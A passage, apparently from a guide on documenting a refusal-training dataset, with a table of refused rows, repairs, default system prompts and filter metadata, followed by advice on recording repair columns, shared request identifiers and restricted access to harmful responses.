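| Refused rows by category and field | System prompt field: 495 refusals, 400 for harmful requests and 95 for benign ones, followed by the count for each category and language |
| How each row was repaired | Default added to 200 harmful and 95 benign rows. Specific prompts given to 200 harmful rows |
| Default text and where it appears | "You are a helpful assistant", in 3,095 rows, 200 of them harmful |
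| Rows changed for balance | 2,800 benign rows whose own system prompts the builder replaced with the default |
| Rows lost | None |
| Generator and filter | Model name and version, provider, dates of the calls, and number of blocked calls |
| Policy and checks | Version of the refusal policy, detector used, and its error rates on a hand-checked sample |

The published rows should keep the column that marks each repair, because totals are not enough to trace a failure. If a response was borrowed from another row, the column should also identify that row. López-Ávila and colleagues used each borrowed refusal at most five times in one of their pipelines, and users of the data can check such a limit only if the source row is recorded.

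Rows that come from the same original request should share an identifier. The dataset in *How I Aligned Your Model* records which rows come from the same request, and its builders used this to put all versions of a request in either the training data or the test data.

The builder can publish the counts without publishing every failed or harmful response. Xie and colleagues restrict access to their human-labelled responses because some contain insults or could help someone commit a crime.
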